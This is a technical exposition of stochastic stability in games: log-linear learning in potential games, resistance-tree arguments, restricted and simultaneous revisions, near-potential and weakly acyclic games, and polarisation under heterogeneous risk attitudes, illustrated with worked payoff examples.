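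Many games have no potential. In a game with a potential φ, if players move around a loop of profiles, φ returns to its starting value, so the movers' payoff changes must add up to zero. In the effort game, if both workers start at high, the first switches to low, then the second does, and they switch back in the same order, the changes are −2, +3, −3 and +2. But in the earlier three-by-three game where play cycled forever, each of the four best responses raised the mover's payoff by 1, for a total of 4, so that game has no potential. Blume notes that it is enough to check loops in which two players each switch and switch back, because all longer loops can be built from them.

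A best response never lowers φ. If players revise one at a time and make no mistakes, φ therefore rises until no player can raise it by changing only their own action. The resulting profile is a local maximum of φ and a Nash equilibrium, and a game can have several of these maxima.

The potential measures incentives to deviate, so its maximiser need not be good for the players. *Finite-time convergence to an $\epsilon$-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024) calls a potential maximiser an efficient equilibrium, but in the effort game the maximiser is both-low, even though both workers prefer both-high. Shamma (2010), in *Learning Dynamics and Equilibrium Selection*, makes the same distinction for drivers choosing roads. The potential there is the negative of a sum over roads, in which each road contributes its delay with one driver, plus its delay with two, and so on up to its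 current traffic. Total delay instead counts each road's current delay once for every driver on it.

### Blume's stationary distribution

Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, introduced log-linear learning to game theory. In an exact potential game, its stationary distribution is

μ(a) = exp(βφ(a)) / Σ exp(βφ(b)),

where the sum runs over all profiles b.

To prove this, take two profiles a and a′ that differ only in player i's action. The chain moves from a to a′ with probability

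P(a, a′) = (1/n) × exp(βu_i(a′)) / Z,

where Z adds up exp(β × payoff) over all of player i's actions. The others' actions are the same at both profiles, so Z is the same for the move back, and it cancels from the ratio:

P(a, a′) / P(a′, a) = exp(β(u_i(a′) − u_i(a))) = exp(β(φ(a′) − φ(a))).

This equals μ(a′)/μ(a), so μ(a)P(a, a′) = μ(a′)P(a′, a). Every pair of profiles therefore satisfies the detailed balance condition used earlier for the ten workers, so μ is stationary.

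For the two workers at β = 1, the weights are e³ for both-low, e² for both-high and 1 for each mixed profile. The shares are about 68 per cent for both-low, 25 per cent for both-high and 3 per cent for each mixed profile. At β = 5, both-low has more than 99 per cent. In general, as β goes to infinity, the combined share of the profiles with the highest potential goes to 100 per cent, so these are exactly the stochastically stable profiles.

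Physicists call this formula the Gibbs measure. *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012) points out that log-linear learning in a potential game is the same Markov chain as Glauber dynamics, a standard model in statistical physics.

The proof still works if some players revise more often than others. The same player makes a move and its reverse, so her revision rate cancels just as 1/n did. This result depends on the exact potential. In simulations of a five-player game without an exact potential, *Priority Coordination Games* (2026) finds that unequal revision rates change the stationary distribution even when choices are almost random. Blume also proved a converse, that log-linear learning satisfies detailed balance only if the game has a potential.

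### Play on a network

Suppose people on a network play the same symmetric two-player game with each of their neighbours, and that game has a potential. Then the game on the whole network also has a potential, equal to the sum of the two-player potentials over all links. When one person switches strategy, only the potentials on her own links change, each by the same amount as her payoff against that neighbour.

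If the two-player potential is highest when both play some action t, everyone playing t maximises every term of the sum, so log-linear learning selects t on any network. In the earlier grid example, the risky action paid 10 if matched and 0 otherwise, and the safe action always paid 6. The potential of a link is 4 if both ends play risky, 6 if both play safe and 0 otherwise. Log-linear learning therefore selects all-safe on every network, whereas the argument with uniform mistakes needed a large grid.

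The shape of the network matters again when people want to differ from their neighbours. Blume considers a payoff of 1 for differing and 0 for matching. If four people are each linked only to a fifth in the centre, the potential is highest when the four play one action and the centre plays the other. Three people all linked to one another can't all differ, so the potential is highest at every two-to-one split, and these six of the eight profiles are stochastically stable.

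### The same result from trees

Resistance trees lead to the same selection, and the argument also covers chains whose stationary distribution has no simple formula. Under log-linear learning, a move's resistance is the payoff it gives up relative to a best response. The best-response payoff is the same for a move from a to a′ and its reverse, so

r(a, a′) − r(a′, a) = u_i(a) − u_i(a′) = φ(a) − φ(a′).

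The resistance of a move minus that of its reverse therefore equals the potential before the move minus the potential after it. When these differences are added along a path, the intermediate potentials cancel, so the path's resistance minus that of its reverse equals the potential at the path's start minus the potential at its end.

Now take the minimum tree rooted at x and let y be any other profile. The tree contains a path from y to x. Reverse every edge on that path and leave the rest of the tree alone. Each profile except y now has one outgoing edge, and all of them lead to y, so the result is a tree rooted at y. Reversing the path has added φ(x) − φ(y) to its resistance. The minimum tree rooted at y can't have more resistance than this one, so

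γ(y) + φ(y) ≤ γ(x) + φ(x),

where γ is the stochastic potential. Starting from the minimum tree rooted at y gives the opposite inequality. The sum γ + φ is therefore the same at every profile, and the profile with the lowest stochastic potential is the one with the highest potential. For the two workers the sum is 5:

| profile | potential φ | stochastic potential γ |
|---|---|---|
| **both high** | 2 | 3 |
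| **both low** | 3 | 2 |
| **either mixed profile** | 0 | 5 |

### A check on a ring

In this example, n players sit on a ring, each with two neighbours. A player receives a payoff of 1 + a for each neighbour matched on x, 1 for each neighbour matched on y, and 0 for each mismatch, with a between 0 and 1. All-x and all-y are the only recurrent classes. The ring has n links, so the potential φ is n(1 + a) at all-x and n at all-y, a difference of na.

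To leave all-y, one player must switch to x, which lowers her payoff by 2. Each of her neighbours then has one neighbour playing x and one playing y, and would get 1 + a from x and 1 from y. Their best response is x, which then spreads around the ring without further mistakes, so the resistance is 2.

To leave all-x, one player gives up 2(1 + a) by switching to y. The next player along has one neighbour on each action and gives up a by following her. So does each player after that, until the last, who has two neighbours on y and switches for free. The total is

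2(1 + a) + (n − 2)a = 2 + na.

No path from all-x to all-y has a lower resistance. The reverse of any such path leaves all-y, so it has a resistance of at least 2. The path itself has a resistance na higher than its reverse, which makes it at least na + 2.

The stochastic potential is therefore 2 for all-x and 2 + na for all-y, and adding φ gives n + 2 + na in both cases.

With ten players, a = 0.2 and β = 2, all-x is e⁴, or about 55, times as common as all-y. This ratio doesn't determine how often the ring is at either profile. With a thousand players and the same a and β, profiles with exactly one y-player are together about eight times as common as all-x, because there are a thousand of them. All-x has most of the probability only when β is large enough for the size of the ring.

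### Restricted moves

The path-reversal argument requires a player's best-response payoff to be the same before and after she moves. This can fail if her current action limits what she can do next. Marden and Shamma (2012), in *Revisiting log-linear learning*, asked how far one can relax the assumptions of log-linear learning and still select only potential maximisers. An example in Shamma's 2010 talk shows how easily restricted moves can upset the selection. Both players receive the same payoff, which is therefore also the potential:

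| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| **D** | 10 | −10 | −10 |

The strict equilibria are (D, L), which has a payoff of 10 and maximises the potential, and (U, R), which has a payoff of 9. If the column player can choose any action, the path of least resistance from (U, R) to (D, L) starts with her switching to L, which lowers her payoff by 9. The row player then best-responds with D. The path back starts with the row player switching to U, at a loss of 10, after which the column player best-responds with R. Since leaving (D, L) requires a larger loss than leaving (U, R), (D, L) is stochastically stable.

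Suppose that the column player must pass through M to move between L and R, and that she follows the logit rule among the actions open to her. To leave (U, R), she first moves to M, giving up 9. At M she can choose any action, and R would still give her 9, so moving to L gives up another 9. The total resistance rises from 9 to 18. A route in which the row player moves to D while the column player is at M has a total resistance of 19.

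The path from (D, L) back to (U, R) still has resistance 10. After the row player moves to U, the column player at L can choose only L or M. Both give her a payoff of 0, so she can move to M without a mistake, and from there R is her best response. The stochastic potential is now 10 for (U, R) and 18 for (D, L), so (U, R) is the only stochastically stable profile. The restriction makes (U, R) more likely than (D, L) by a factor of order exp(8β), whereas without it (D, L) was more likely by a factor of order exp(β).

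The problem is the step between (U, L) and (U, M). Both profiles have a potential of 0, so the step should have the same resistance in both directions. But its resistance is 9 from M to L and 0 from L to M, because R is available only from M.

### Binary log-linear learning

Marden and Shamma's remedy is binary log-linear learning, in which the revising player considers a single alternative drawn from the actions open to her. A switch that lowers her payoff has a resistance equal to her loss, and any other switch has zero resistance. The actions she did not draw don't affect the resistance, so the resistance of a move minus that of its reverse again equals the drop in potential, and the path-reversal argument works as before.

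In the example, the column player still loses 9 by moving from R to M. At M, she compares M only with L. Both give her a payoff of 0, so moving to L has zero resistance. The resistance of leaving (U, R) is therefore 9 again, and the resistance of leaving (D, L) is 10, so the potential maximiser (D, L) is stochastically stable.

*Communication-Free Distributed Coverage for Networked Systems* (Yazıcıoğlu, Egerstedt and Shamma, 2015) gives the theorem's two conditions on the restrictions. Each player must be able to get from any action to any other through allowed steps, which keeps the noisy chain irreducible. She must also be able to undo every allowed step, which ensures that a reversed path exists.

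One application of binary log-linear learning is to mobile sensors that try to cover as much of a network as possible but can move only to a neighbouring node. Each sensor's payoff is the number of nodes that it alone covers. When a sensor moves, the number of nodes covered by the others stays the same, so total coverage changes by the same amount as the sensor's payoff and is therefore a potential. Sensors that accept only improvements can get stuck where any move by one sensor reduces coverage. Under binary log-linear learning with little noise, they spend almost all their time in positions with the greatest possible coverage.

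Shamma notes that the stationary distribution is no longer known in general. But if players draw uniformly from their allowed actions, detailed balance still gives a formula, in which each profile's weight is exp(βφ) times the product, over all players, of the number of actions open to each player there. In the two-by-three game, this multiplies the weight of profiles in column M by 3/2 relative to the others. If players favour some alternatives when they draw, there may be no such formula, but the resistances stay the same because the drawing probabilities are constants.

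### Several players revising at once

Log-linear learning lets only one player revise at a time, and its selection of potential maximisers depends on this restriction. If several players revise in the same period, each responds to the others' previous actions, and together they can reach a profile that none of them would have moved to alone. The resistance of such a joint move is the sum of the revisers' separate losses.

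Suppose three players each choose old or new and all receive the same payoff. The payoff is 10 if everyone chooses old and 9 if everyone chooses new. It is 8 if only player 1 or only player 2 chooses new, −5 if players 1 and 2 choose new while player 3 chooses old, and 0 at every other profile. When one player revises at a time, moving from all-old to all-new has resistance 10 and moving back has resistance 9, so all-old is stochastically stable.

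If any group can revise together, the first two players can both switch to new from all-old. Each loses only 2 against the others' current actions, so the joint move has a resistance of 4. The resulting profile has a value of −5, and the third player's best response there is new, which completes the move to all-new. Leaving all-new still has a resistance of 9 because every player loses at least 9 by switching. All-new is now the only stochastically stable profile, although all-old has the higher potential.

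Joint moves can even make a profile that is not a Nash equilibrium stochastically stable. *On the convergence of logit-response to (strict) Nash equilibria* (Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, 2016) discusses a game in which two players both get 0 if they both choose B and 1 otherwise. When both choose A, each is indifferent, so both can switch to B at once with zero resistance. If each player revises independently with probability one half, the long-run share of time in which both play B approaches about 3 per cent as β goes to infinity.

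Penna (2015), in *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics*, finds the same problem on a larger scale when people choose machines for their jobs and want a lightly loaded one. Suppose three equal jobs are split two and one between two machines. Either job on the busier machine could move without loss, because it would still share a machine with one other job. If both move together, all three jobs end up on the same machine. Any group of them can then move to the empty one, so every allocation is stochastically stable. When only one person revises at a time, only the two-to-one splits are stochastically stable. When people can revise together, with m machines and many equal jobs, the busiest machine in the worst stochastically stable allocation has almost m times the load of the busiest machine in the best allocation.

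Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, in *Robust stochastic stability*, prove that potential maximisers remain selected under any revision process in symmetric two-action games that are supermodular, meaning that a player gains more from the higher action when others take it too. The workers' effort game is one of these. A direct jump between its two equilibria has twice the resistance of a path in which one worker slips and the other then best-responds, so joint revision does not make it easier to move between them.

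### Weighted potentials

The payoffs must also match the potential exactly. In a weighted potential game, player i's payoff changes by w_i times the change in φ, where the positive weight w_i can differ between players. The potential still ranks each player's actions correctly, and best responses still increase it. But Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010) showed in *The logit-response dynamics* that the selection of maximisers does not extend beyond exact potential games, and they later called this selection a knife-edge result.

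A two-by-two game is enough to show the failure. Suppose both players get the payoffs in this table:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4 | 0 |
| **B** | 2 | 3 |

The easiest way to leave (A, A) is for the row player to switch, which has resistance 2. The easiest way to leave (B, B) is for the column player to switch, which has resistance 1. The potential maximiser (A, A) is therefore stochastically stable.

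Multiplying the column player's payoffs by 5 leaves her best responses unchanged and makes the table a weighted potential with weights 1 and 5. Leaving (A, A) still has resistance 2, because the row player makes the mistake. But the column player now loses 5 by leaving (B, B), so the exit with the least resistance is a switch by the row player, with resistance 3. The stable profile is therefore (B, B), although (A, A) still has the higher potential. Any multiple above 2 has this effect.

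Multiplying a player's payoffs by 5 has the same effect on her choices as raising her β to five times everyone else's. The potential maximiser of an exact potential game can therefore also fail to be stochastically stable if one player is much less prone to mistakes than another.

Log-linear learning still approximately maximizes potential in games that are close enough to an exact potential game. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2011) defines the distance between two games as the largest difference between the payoff changes that the same single-player move produces in each. If a game with h profiles is within distance δ of an exact potential game, log-linear learning selects only profiles that come within 4δ(h − 1) of the maximum of that potential game's potential.

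This bound guarantees that the selected profiles come close to maximising the potential as δ goes to zero, but it is often too loose to be useful. In one of the paper's two-by-two examples, δ is 2, so the bound allows a shortfall of 24. The potential varies by only 10 across that game, so the bound excludes no profile, even though the game has only one equilibrium. With twenty players and two actions each, h is about a million, and δ would have to be tiny for the bound to exclude any profile.

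## Games without a potential function

Most games have no exact potential. Log-linear learning still has a unique stationary distribution in such a game, and resistance trees still identify its stochastically stable states. But the formula exp(βφ) and the path-reversal argument from the previous section no longer apply.

### What goes missing

Candogan and colleagues give an example with two players, where the row player's payoff comes first:

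| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8, 2 | 8, 8 |
| **B** | 2, 2 | 12, 10 |

The only Nash equilibrium is (B, B). If the players move from (A, A) to (A, B), (B, B), (B, A) and back to (A, A), the movers' payoffs change by +6, +4, −8 and +6. In a potential game these changes would sum to zero, but here they sum to 8.

Under log-linear learning, the probability of a move divided by the probability of its reverse is exp(β × the mover's payoff change). If detailed balance held, this ratio would equal the ratio of the two profiles' long-run shares. The product of these ratios around a loop would then be 1, because each share appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. Here the product is exp(8β), so detailed balance fails for every β above 0, and the players go around the loop more often in this direction than in reverse.

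Without detailed balance, usually no simple function of a profile gives its long-run share of time. The Markov chain tree formula still gives the shares exactly, but it requires a sum over trees, each of which has 1,023 edges in a game with ten players and two actions each.

Without a potential function, the resistance of a path minus that of its reverse depends on the route as well as the endpoints. The path from (A, A) to (B, B) through (A, B) has zero resistance because both steps are best responses, while its reverse has resistance 4 + 6 = 10. The path through (B, A) has resistance 6, and its reverse has resistance 8. The difference is therefore −10 on the first route and −2 on the second. With a potential function, both would equal the potential at the start minus the potential at the end. Reversing a path inside a tree still produces a tree, but the change in resistance depends on which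 path the tree contains.

Young's theorem needs neither detailed balance nor a potential, because the tree formula behind it holds for every irreducible chain.

### Waste and revision trees

For the logit rule, Alós-Ferrer and Netzer worked out what the theorem's resistances are under any revision process. Suppose play moves from profile s to profile s′ in one period, and J is the set of players who revise. J must contain everyone whose action changes, and it may also contain players who revise and keep their action. The waste of the transition is

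W(s, s′, J) = Σ [max u_j(a, s_−j) − u_j(s′_j, s_−j)],

where the sum runs over the players j in J and the maximum runs over all of player j's actions a. Each term is the payoff that a reviser gives up compared with a best response to the others' old actions. As before, the revisers' losses add up, so with ε = exp(−β) the waste is the exponent in the transition's probability.

If several sets J allow the same transition, the resistance is the smallest waste among them. For example, when the two workers move from HL to both-low, the waste is 0 if only the first revises and 2 if the second also revises and keeps low effort, so the resistance is 0.

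A revision tree is a rooted tree on all the action profiles, with each edge labelled by a revising set that allows it. Its waste is the sum of the wastes of its edges. The stochastic potential of a profile is the smallest waste of any revision tree rooted there, and the stable profiles are again those with the lowest stochastic potential. The only condition on the revision process is that every player belongs to some set that revises with positive probability.

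For example, suppose both workers revise in every period. Moving to a mixed profile wastes 2 from both-high and 3 from both-low. From either mixed profile, the workers can swap actions with no waste, move to both-low with a waste of 2, or move to both-high with a waste of 3. The minimum waste of a revision tree is therefore 4 when it is rooted at both-low, 5 at either mixed profile and 6 at both-high. Both-low is stochastically stable because its tree has the least waste.

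We can check this against an exact formula from Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012), in *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local Interaction Games*. They prove that when everyone revises at once, detailed balance holds exactly in games where each player plays a two-player potential game with each neighbour on a network. A potential alone is therefore not enough once players revise together. The workers' game qualifies, as a network with one link, and its weights are

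- (1 + e^(3β))² for both-low,
- (1 + e^(2β))(1 + e^(3β)) for each mixed profile,
- (1 + e^(2β))² for both-high.

For large β these grow like e^(6β), e^(5β) and e^(4β), so the gaps between the exponents match the tree wastes. At β = 1 the shares are about 51 per cent for both-low, 20 per cent for each mixed profile and 8 per cent for both-high. When only one worker revised at a time, they were 68, 3 and 25 per cent. Yet the average number of workers choosing high effort is 0.57 in both cases. Auletta and colleagues show that this agreement holds for every two-player potential game, and more generally on networks that split into two groups with links only between them.

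### Weakly acyclic games

A game is weakly acyclic if best responses can lead from every profile to a strict Nash equilibrium. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer later proved that in these games, every stochastically stable profile under the logit rule is a strict Nash equilibrium if each player sometimes revises alone, regardless of which larger groups can also revise together.

To prove it, take a profile s₀ that is not a strict equilibrium and a revision tree rooted at s₀ with the least waste. Let s₀, s₁, …, s_m be a best-response path that ends when it first reaches a strict equilibrium. Adding the edge from s₀ to s₁ and deleting the edge that leaves s₁ gives a tree rooted at s₁. Repeating this step for each later edge of the path moves the root to s_m.

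The added edges have no waste, because each is a best response by one player who can revise alone. The last deleted edge led out of a strict equilibrium, so at least one player gave up her only best response, and the edge had positive waste. The new tree therefore has less waste than the old one, so s₀ can't be stochastically stable. At least one profile must be stochastically stable, and every such profile is a strict equilibrium.

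The same conclusion holds because the strict equilibria are the only recurrent classes in these games. That argument doesn't use the logit rule, so the result also applies under uniform mistakes.

In their 2010 paper, Alós-Ferrer and Netzer incorrectly stated that the logit rule leads to Nash equilibria in every best-response potential game, meaning a game where no cycle of best responses makes a player strictly better off. A game from the previous section is a counterexample. It has an exact potential, but two players could jump together to both-B, which is not an equilibrium. In 2014 Coucheney and co-authors pointed out that the proof needs every best response to be unique. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer then showed that it is enough for every pure Nash equilibrium to be strict, which is a weaker condition, because the game is then weakly acyclic.

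#### A potential that only counts steps

Weakly acyclic games have a much weaker kind of potential. In *Priority Rules, Potentials and Weak Potentials in Weakly Acyclic Games*, Milchtaich (2017) defines a weak potential as a function that, at every non-equilibrium profile, increases under at least one available best response. An exact potential must increase with every best response that improves the mover's payoff. One weak potential assigns each profile the negative of the number of best responses on the shortest path from it to an equilibrium.

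In one of his examples, three players have two actions each. Best responses can take them around a loop of six profiles, but at three of these profiles a player can instead move straight to the only equilibrium. If the revising player is chosen at random, they eventually leave the loop. But a weak potential can't be used to choose among several equilibria, because it is the number of steps left to reach an equilibrium and so is zero at all of them.

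Milchtaich also lets a best-response path end at an equilibrium that isn't strict, whereas Young requires a strict one. Games in which players move in turn and see all earlier moves are weakly acyclic in Milchtaich's sense, but their equilibria are often not strict, because a player's plan for a situation that never arises doesn't affect her payoff. The theorem above may therefore not apply to these games.

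#### How common they are

Many games with a pure Nash equilibrium are weakly acyclic. In *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023) call a game connected if best responses can lead from every profile that is not a pure Nash equilibrium to every pure Nash equilibrium. They show that, among games with no payoff ties and at least one pure equilibrium, all but a tiny fraction are connected when there are enough players relative to the number of actions. Without ties, every pure equilibrium is strict, so these connected games are all weakly acyclic.

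In a connected game, a single mistake at an equilibrium leads to a profile that is not an equilibrium, and from there best responses can reach any other equilibrium. Under uniform mistakes, every transition between equilibria has resistance 1, so all trees have the same total resistance and every pure equilibrium is stochastically stable. Under the logit rule, the resistance of leaving an equilibrium is the smallest loss that any player can incur by deviating from it. A tree's total resistance is the sum of these losses over every equilibrium except its root, so the stochastically stable equilibrium is the one for which this smallest loss is largest.

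So in a typical game with many players and independently drawn payoffs, uniform mistakes do not select an equilibrium. The models that made the method famous are exceptions. Counting mistakes selected an equilibrium in the population of ten workers because, after one mistake at all-high, the population can only return to all-high.

The result also depends on having many players. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the number of players is fixed and the number of actions grows, the fraction of games that are not connected approaches a positive limit.

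### When best responses cycle

If a game is not weakly acyclic, a cycle can be stochastically stable even though the game has a strict equilibrium. The following payoffs reproduce an example by Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, in which x and y lie between 0 and 1:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 − x |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 − y | 1, 1 |

The only strict equilibrium is (C, C). When both players choose A or B, each is indifferent between A and B, so best responses can move play among these four profiles forever but never to C.

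The least wasteful way out of the cycle is for the column player to choose C while the row player is at A, which wastes x. The row player then best-responds with C. The least wasteful way out of (C, C) is for the column player to choose B, which wastes y, and the row player's best responses to B are A and B. With two recurrent classes, each root has one tree, so the stochastic potential is x for (C, C) and y for every profile in the cycle. If x is larger than y, the cycle is stochastically stable and the strict equilibrium is not. If x is smaller than y, only the strict equilibrium is stochastically stable, even though the game is not weakly acyclic. Under uniform mistakes, each exit takes one mistake, so the cycle and the equilibrium are both stochastically stable for every x and y.

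The players are indifferent in this cycle, and all four of its profiles are Nash equilibria. The same thing happens without indifference if they play matching pennies there instead. Let the row player get 2 for matching and 1 for not matching when both choose A or B, and let the column player get 1 for matching and 2 for not matching. Raise the payoffs at (C, C) to 2 each, and the column player's payoffs at (A, C) and (C, B) to 2 − x and 2 − y. At every profile in the cycle, one player now wants to move, and (C, C) is the only pure equilibrium. The exits still waste x and y. With x = 0.6 and y = 0.3, the players are more likely to be in the cycle than at (C, C) by a factor of order exp(0.3β).

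Under binary log-linear learning, however, (C, C) is the only stable profile in this version for any x and y. At (A, A) the column player gets 1. If she compares this only with C, which gives her 2 − x, she switches without making a mistake, and the row player follows her to C. Her best response at (A, A) is B, so under the logit rule the same switch has a resistance of x.

#### Matching pennies

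In matching pennies, the row player gets 1 if the two coins match and 0 otherwise, and the column player gets 1 if they don't match. The loser always wants to turn her coin over, so best responses cycle through all four profiles. *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2010) uses the term "sink equilibrium" for a set of states like this, over which best-response play cycles when there is no pure equilibrium.

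The four profiles form a single recurrent class, so each has a stochastic potential of zero and all four are stochastically stable. If both players are equally likely to revise, symmetry gives each profile a stationary probability of one quarter at every β. Detailed balance still fails, because the players move around the cycle more often in one direction than the other. At β = 2, they move forward with probability 0.44 per period and backward with probability 0.06.

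In the limit, the share of time spent in each profile depends on how often each player revises. If the row player revises twice as often as the column player, she soon corrects any mismatch, so each matching profile gets one third of the time and each of the others gets one sixth. The size of the payoffs has no effect in the limit as long as the best responses stay the same. Suppose the row player gets 3 instead of 1 when both coins show heads. The column player then shows heads with probability one quarter in the mixed Nash equilibrium, but still half the time under log-linear learning with equal revision rates as β goes to infinity.

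### Local potentials

Some games have no exact potential but have a local potential, a function that bounds the players' incentives from one side. Suppose each player's actions are ordered and one action profile is the target. The local potential is highest at the target. Whenever a player moves one step toward her target action, the change in her payoff, multiplied by a positive weight, must be at least the change in the local potential. Stephen Morris and Takashi Ui introduced this idea in 2005 for a different problem, the robustness of equilibria to incomplete information.

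In *Log-linear dynamics and local potential*, Okada and Tercieux (2012) proved that a local potential maximizer is stochastically stable under log-linear learning if either the payoffs or the local potential is supermodular. The working-paper version states the result for constant weights.

In the workers' game, suppose the second worker's payoff for choosing low effort against high effort rises from 3 to 4 and all other payoffs stay the same. The payoff changes around the loop no longer cancel, so the game has no exact potential. But the old function, with value 2 at both-high, 3 at both-low and 0 elsewhere, is still a local potential with both-low as the target. When the second worker switches from high to low against high effort, the function falls by 2 and her payoff falls by only 1. The other payoff changes match the function exactly. Both-low is therefore stable, which agrees with the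 resistances of 1 for leaving both-high and 3 for leaving both-low.

Okada and Tercieux also give an example in which the target is not stable because supermodularity fails. Unequal weights can also keep the target from being stable, for the reason given in the previous section. For two-by-two games, Okada and Tercieux propose a modified version of log-linear learning that selects the target for any positive weights.

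### Games close to a potential game

Loops give a lower limit on the distance from a game to the nearest potential game, measured as before by the largest difference in payoff changes. In the example at the start of this section, the payoff changes around a loop of four moves add up to 8. They would have to add up to zero in a potential game, so at least one of them must change by 2 or more. Candogan and colleagues report a potential game at exactly this distance:

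| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7, 3 | 9, 7 |
| **B** | 3, 1 | 11, 11 |

The nearest potential game can be found by convex optimisation, because the condition that the deviating players' payoff changes sum to zero around every loop is a set of linear equations in the payoffs.

Best responses can cycle in a game near a potential game, but only among profiles where no player can gain much by deviating. Let h be the number of profiles and δ the game's distance from the potential game. A best-response cycle has at most h steps. The players' gains around the cycle would sum to zero in the potential game, so they sum to at most δh in the actual game. None of these gains is negative, so none exceeds δh. By this argument, players who best-respond one at a time end up at profiles where no one can gain more than δh.

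*Asymmetric Network Games* (2025) builds a stopping rule on the same idea. It uses a function whose change is within α of the moving player's payoff change, and players move only if they gain more than α + ε, where ε is a small fixed positive number. Each move then raises the function by at least ε, so play stops after finitely many moves, when no player can gain more than α + ε by moving.

#### Error bounds with and without noise

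At a fixed level of noise, the stationary distribution is also close to the one given by the potential. When payoff changes differ by δ, each transition probability changes by a factor of at most exp(2δβ). Every tree has h − 1 edges, so each product in the tree formula changes by a factor of at most exp(2δ(h − 1)β). Candogan and colleagues use this to show that no profile's share differs by more than δ(h − 1)β. With four profiles and δ = 0.01, this bound is 3 percentage points at β = 1 and 15 at β = 5. By β = 34 it is above 100 per cent and no longer restricts the shares.

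For stochastically stable profiles there is still a bound, which the previous section gave as a shortfall in potential of at most 4δ(h − 1). In a footnote, Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, in *Learning in Near-Potential Games*, mention that resistance trees improve it to δ(h − 1). They leave out the proof, but path reversal supplies one. Let x be a stable profile and y a profile with the highest potential. In the minimum tree rooted at x, reverse the path from y to x. In a potential game this would change the resistance by φ(x) − φ(y). Here each of the at most h − 1 edges adds an error of at most δ, so

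γ(y) ≤ γ(x) + φ(x) − φ(y) + δ(h − 1).

Since x is stable, γ(x) is no larger than γ(y), so φ(x) must be at least φ(y) − δ(h − 1). In the two-by-two example, φ(x) can therefore be at most 6 below φ(y), compared with 24 under the earlier bound. The potential is 6 at (B, B), 4 at (A, B), 0 at (A, A) and −4 at (B, A). The improved bound rules out (B, A) but still doesn't identify the only equilibrium.

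These bounds need a potential game nearby. Two games can be close to each other and have very different stable states if neither is close to a potential game. Candogan and colleagues give this example, where θ is a small number:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 0 | θ, 2 |

If θ is 0.01, all best responses lead to (B, B), which is a strict equilibrium. If θ is −0.01, the row player prefers A when the column player chooses B, and best responses cycle through all four profiles. If both players are equally likely to revise, the long-run share of (B, B) as β goes to infinity approaches 100 per cent for θ = 0.01 and 25 per cent for θ = −0.01.

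At β = 5, however, solving the two chains gives shares of 51 and 49 per cent. Players this noisy hardly react to a payoff difference of 0.01, and the shares differ substantially only once β is in the hundreds. So the stable state can depend on a payoff difference far too small to affect behaviour at realistic noise levels.

### Two attitudes to risk

In some games best responses never cycle, but people differ so much that an extra equilibrium appears. Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, study a population whose members all have these payoffs:

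| | other plays A | other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4 | 0 |
| **B** | 3 | 2 |

In a population of 100, people meet at random and value uncertain payoffs by the formula (1/b) log E[exp(bR)] introduced earlier. One person revises at a time, with uniform mistakes. Thirty people are risk-seeking (b = 2) and prefer A once 3 people play it. The other 70 are risk-averse (b = −0.5) and prefer A once 88 people play it. A risk-neutral person would switch to A at 67.

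Besides all-A and all-B, there is now a polarised equilibrium in which the risk-seekers play A and everyone else plays B. The number of mistakes needed for each transition is:

| from \ to | all-B | polarised | all-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **all-B** | – | 3 | 58 |
| **polarised** | 28 | – | 58 |
| **all-A** | 28 | 13 | – |

From all-B, three mistakes are enough to make the risk-seekers switch to A, but 28 of the 30 risk-seekers must then err before the rest want to switch back. Going from all-B to all-A takes 58 mistakes, not 3 + 58 = 61, because risk-averse people can make the first three, which then also count toward the 58 needed later.

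The stochastic potentials are 3 + 13 = 16 for the polarised state, 13 + 28 = 41 for all-B and 3 + 58 = 61 for all-A. The population therefore ends up polarised, even though everyone would be better off at all-A by her own valuation. The average payoff is 1.97 in the polarised state, 2 at all-B and 4 at all-A. The wait for polarisation is of order ε^(−3) from all-B and ε^(−13) from all-A.

Mohammadi and colleagues prove that the polarised state is stable exactly when it is at least as easy to enter as to leave in both directions. In a large population, let p be the share of risk-seekers, and let τ₁ and τ₂ be the shares of A-players at which risk-seekers and risk-averse people switch. The condition is then

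2τ₁ ≤ p ≤ 2τ₂ − 1.

Here this means that p is between 4 and 76 per cent. No value of p makes polarisation the only stable outcome unless the two thresholds are more than one half apart. In Philip Neary's earlier model, where the two groups had different payoffs, a stable polarised state was never worse for everyone than a single convention. It can be worse for everyone when the groups differ only in risk attitude.

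#### A function that ranks the states wrongly

To show that best responses never cycle, Mohammadi and colleagues use a function that rises by at least 1 with every best response that changes someone's action:

Ψ = q(q − 1)/2 − K₁i − K₂j.

Here i risk-seekers and j risk-averse people play A, q = i + j, and K₁ and K₂ are the largest numbers of A-players at which risk-seekers and risk-averse people, respectively, still prefer B. With K₁ = 2 and K₂ = 87, Ψ is 375 at the polarised state, 0 at all-B and −1,200 at all-A. Ranking the states by their resistance trees gives the same order.

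The stochastically stable state does not always maximise Ψ. Take 200 people, 170 of them in the more risk-seeking group, with K₁ = 85 and K₂ = 180. Ψ is then 50 at all-A, 0 at all-B and −85 at the polarised state. The stochastic potentials are 97, 96 and 106 respectively, so all-B is stochastically stable although Ψ is highest at all-A. A function that rises with every best response does not necessarily measure how many mistakes are needed to move between equilibria.

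#### Changing people's attitudes

Mohammadi and colleagues consider whether a planner could move the population to all-A by making some of its members more risk-seeking. This could apply to populations that include autonomous agents, whose risk attitudes a designer can set. They start with 100 risk-neutral agents, for whom all-B is stable, and raise b from 0 to 2 for some of them.

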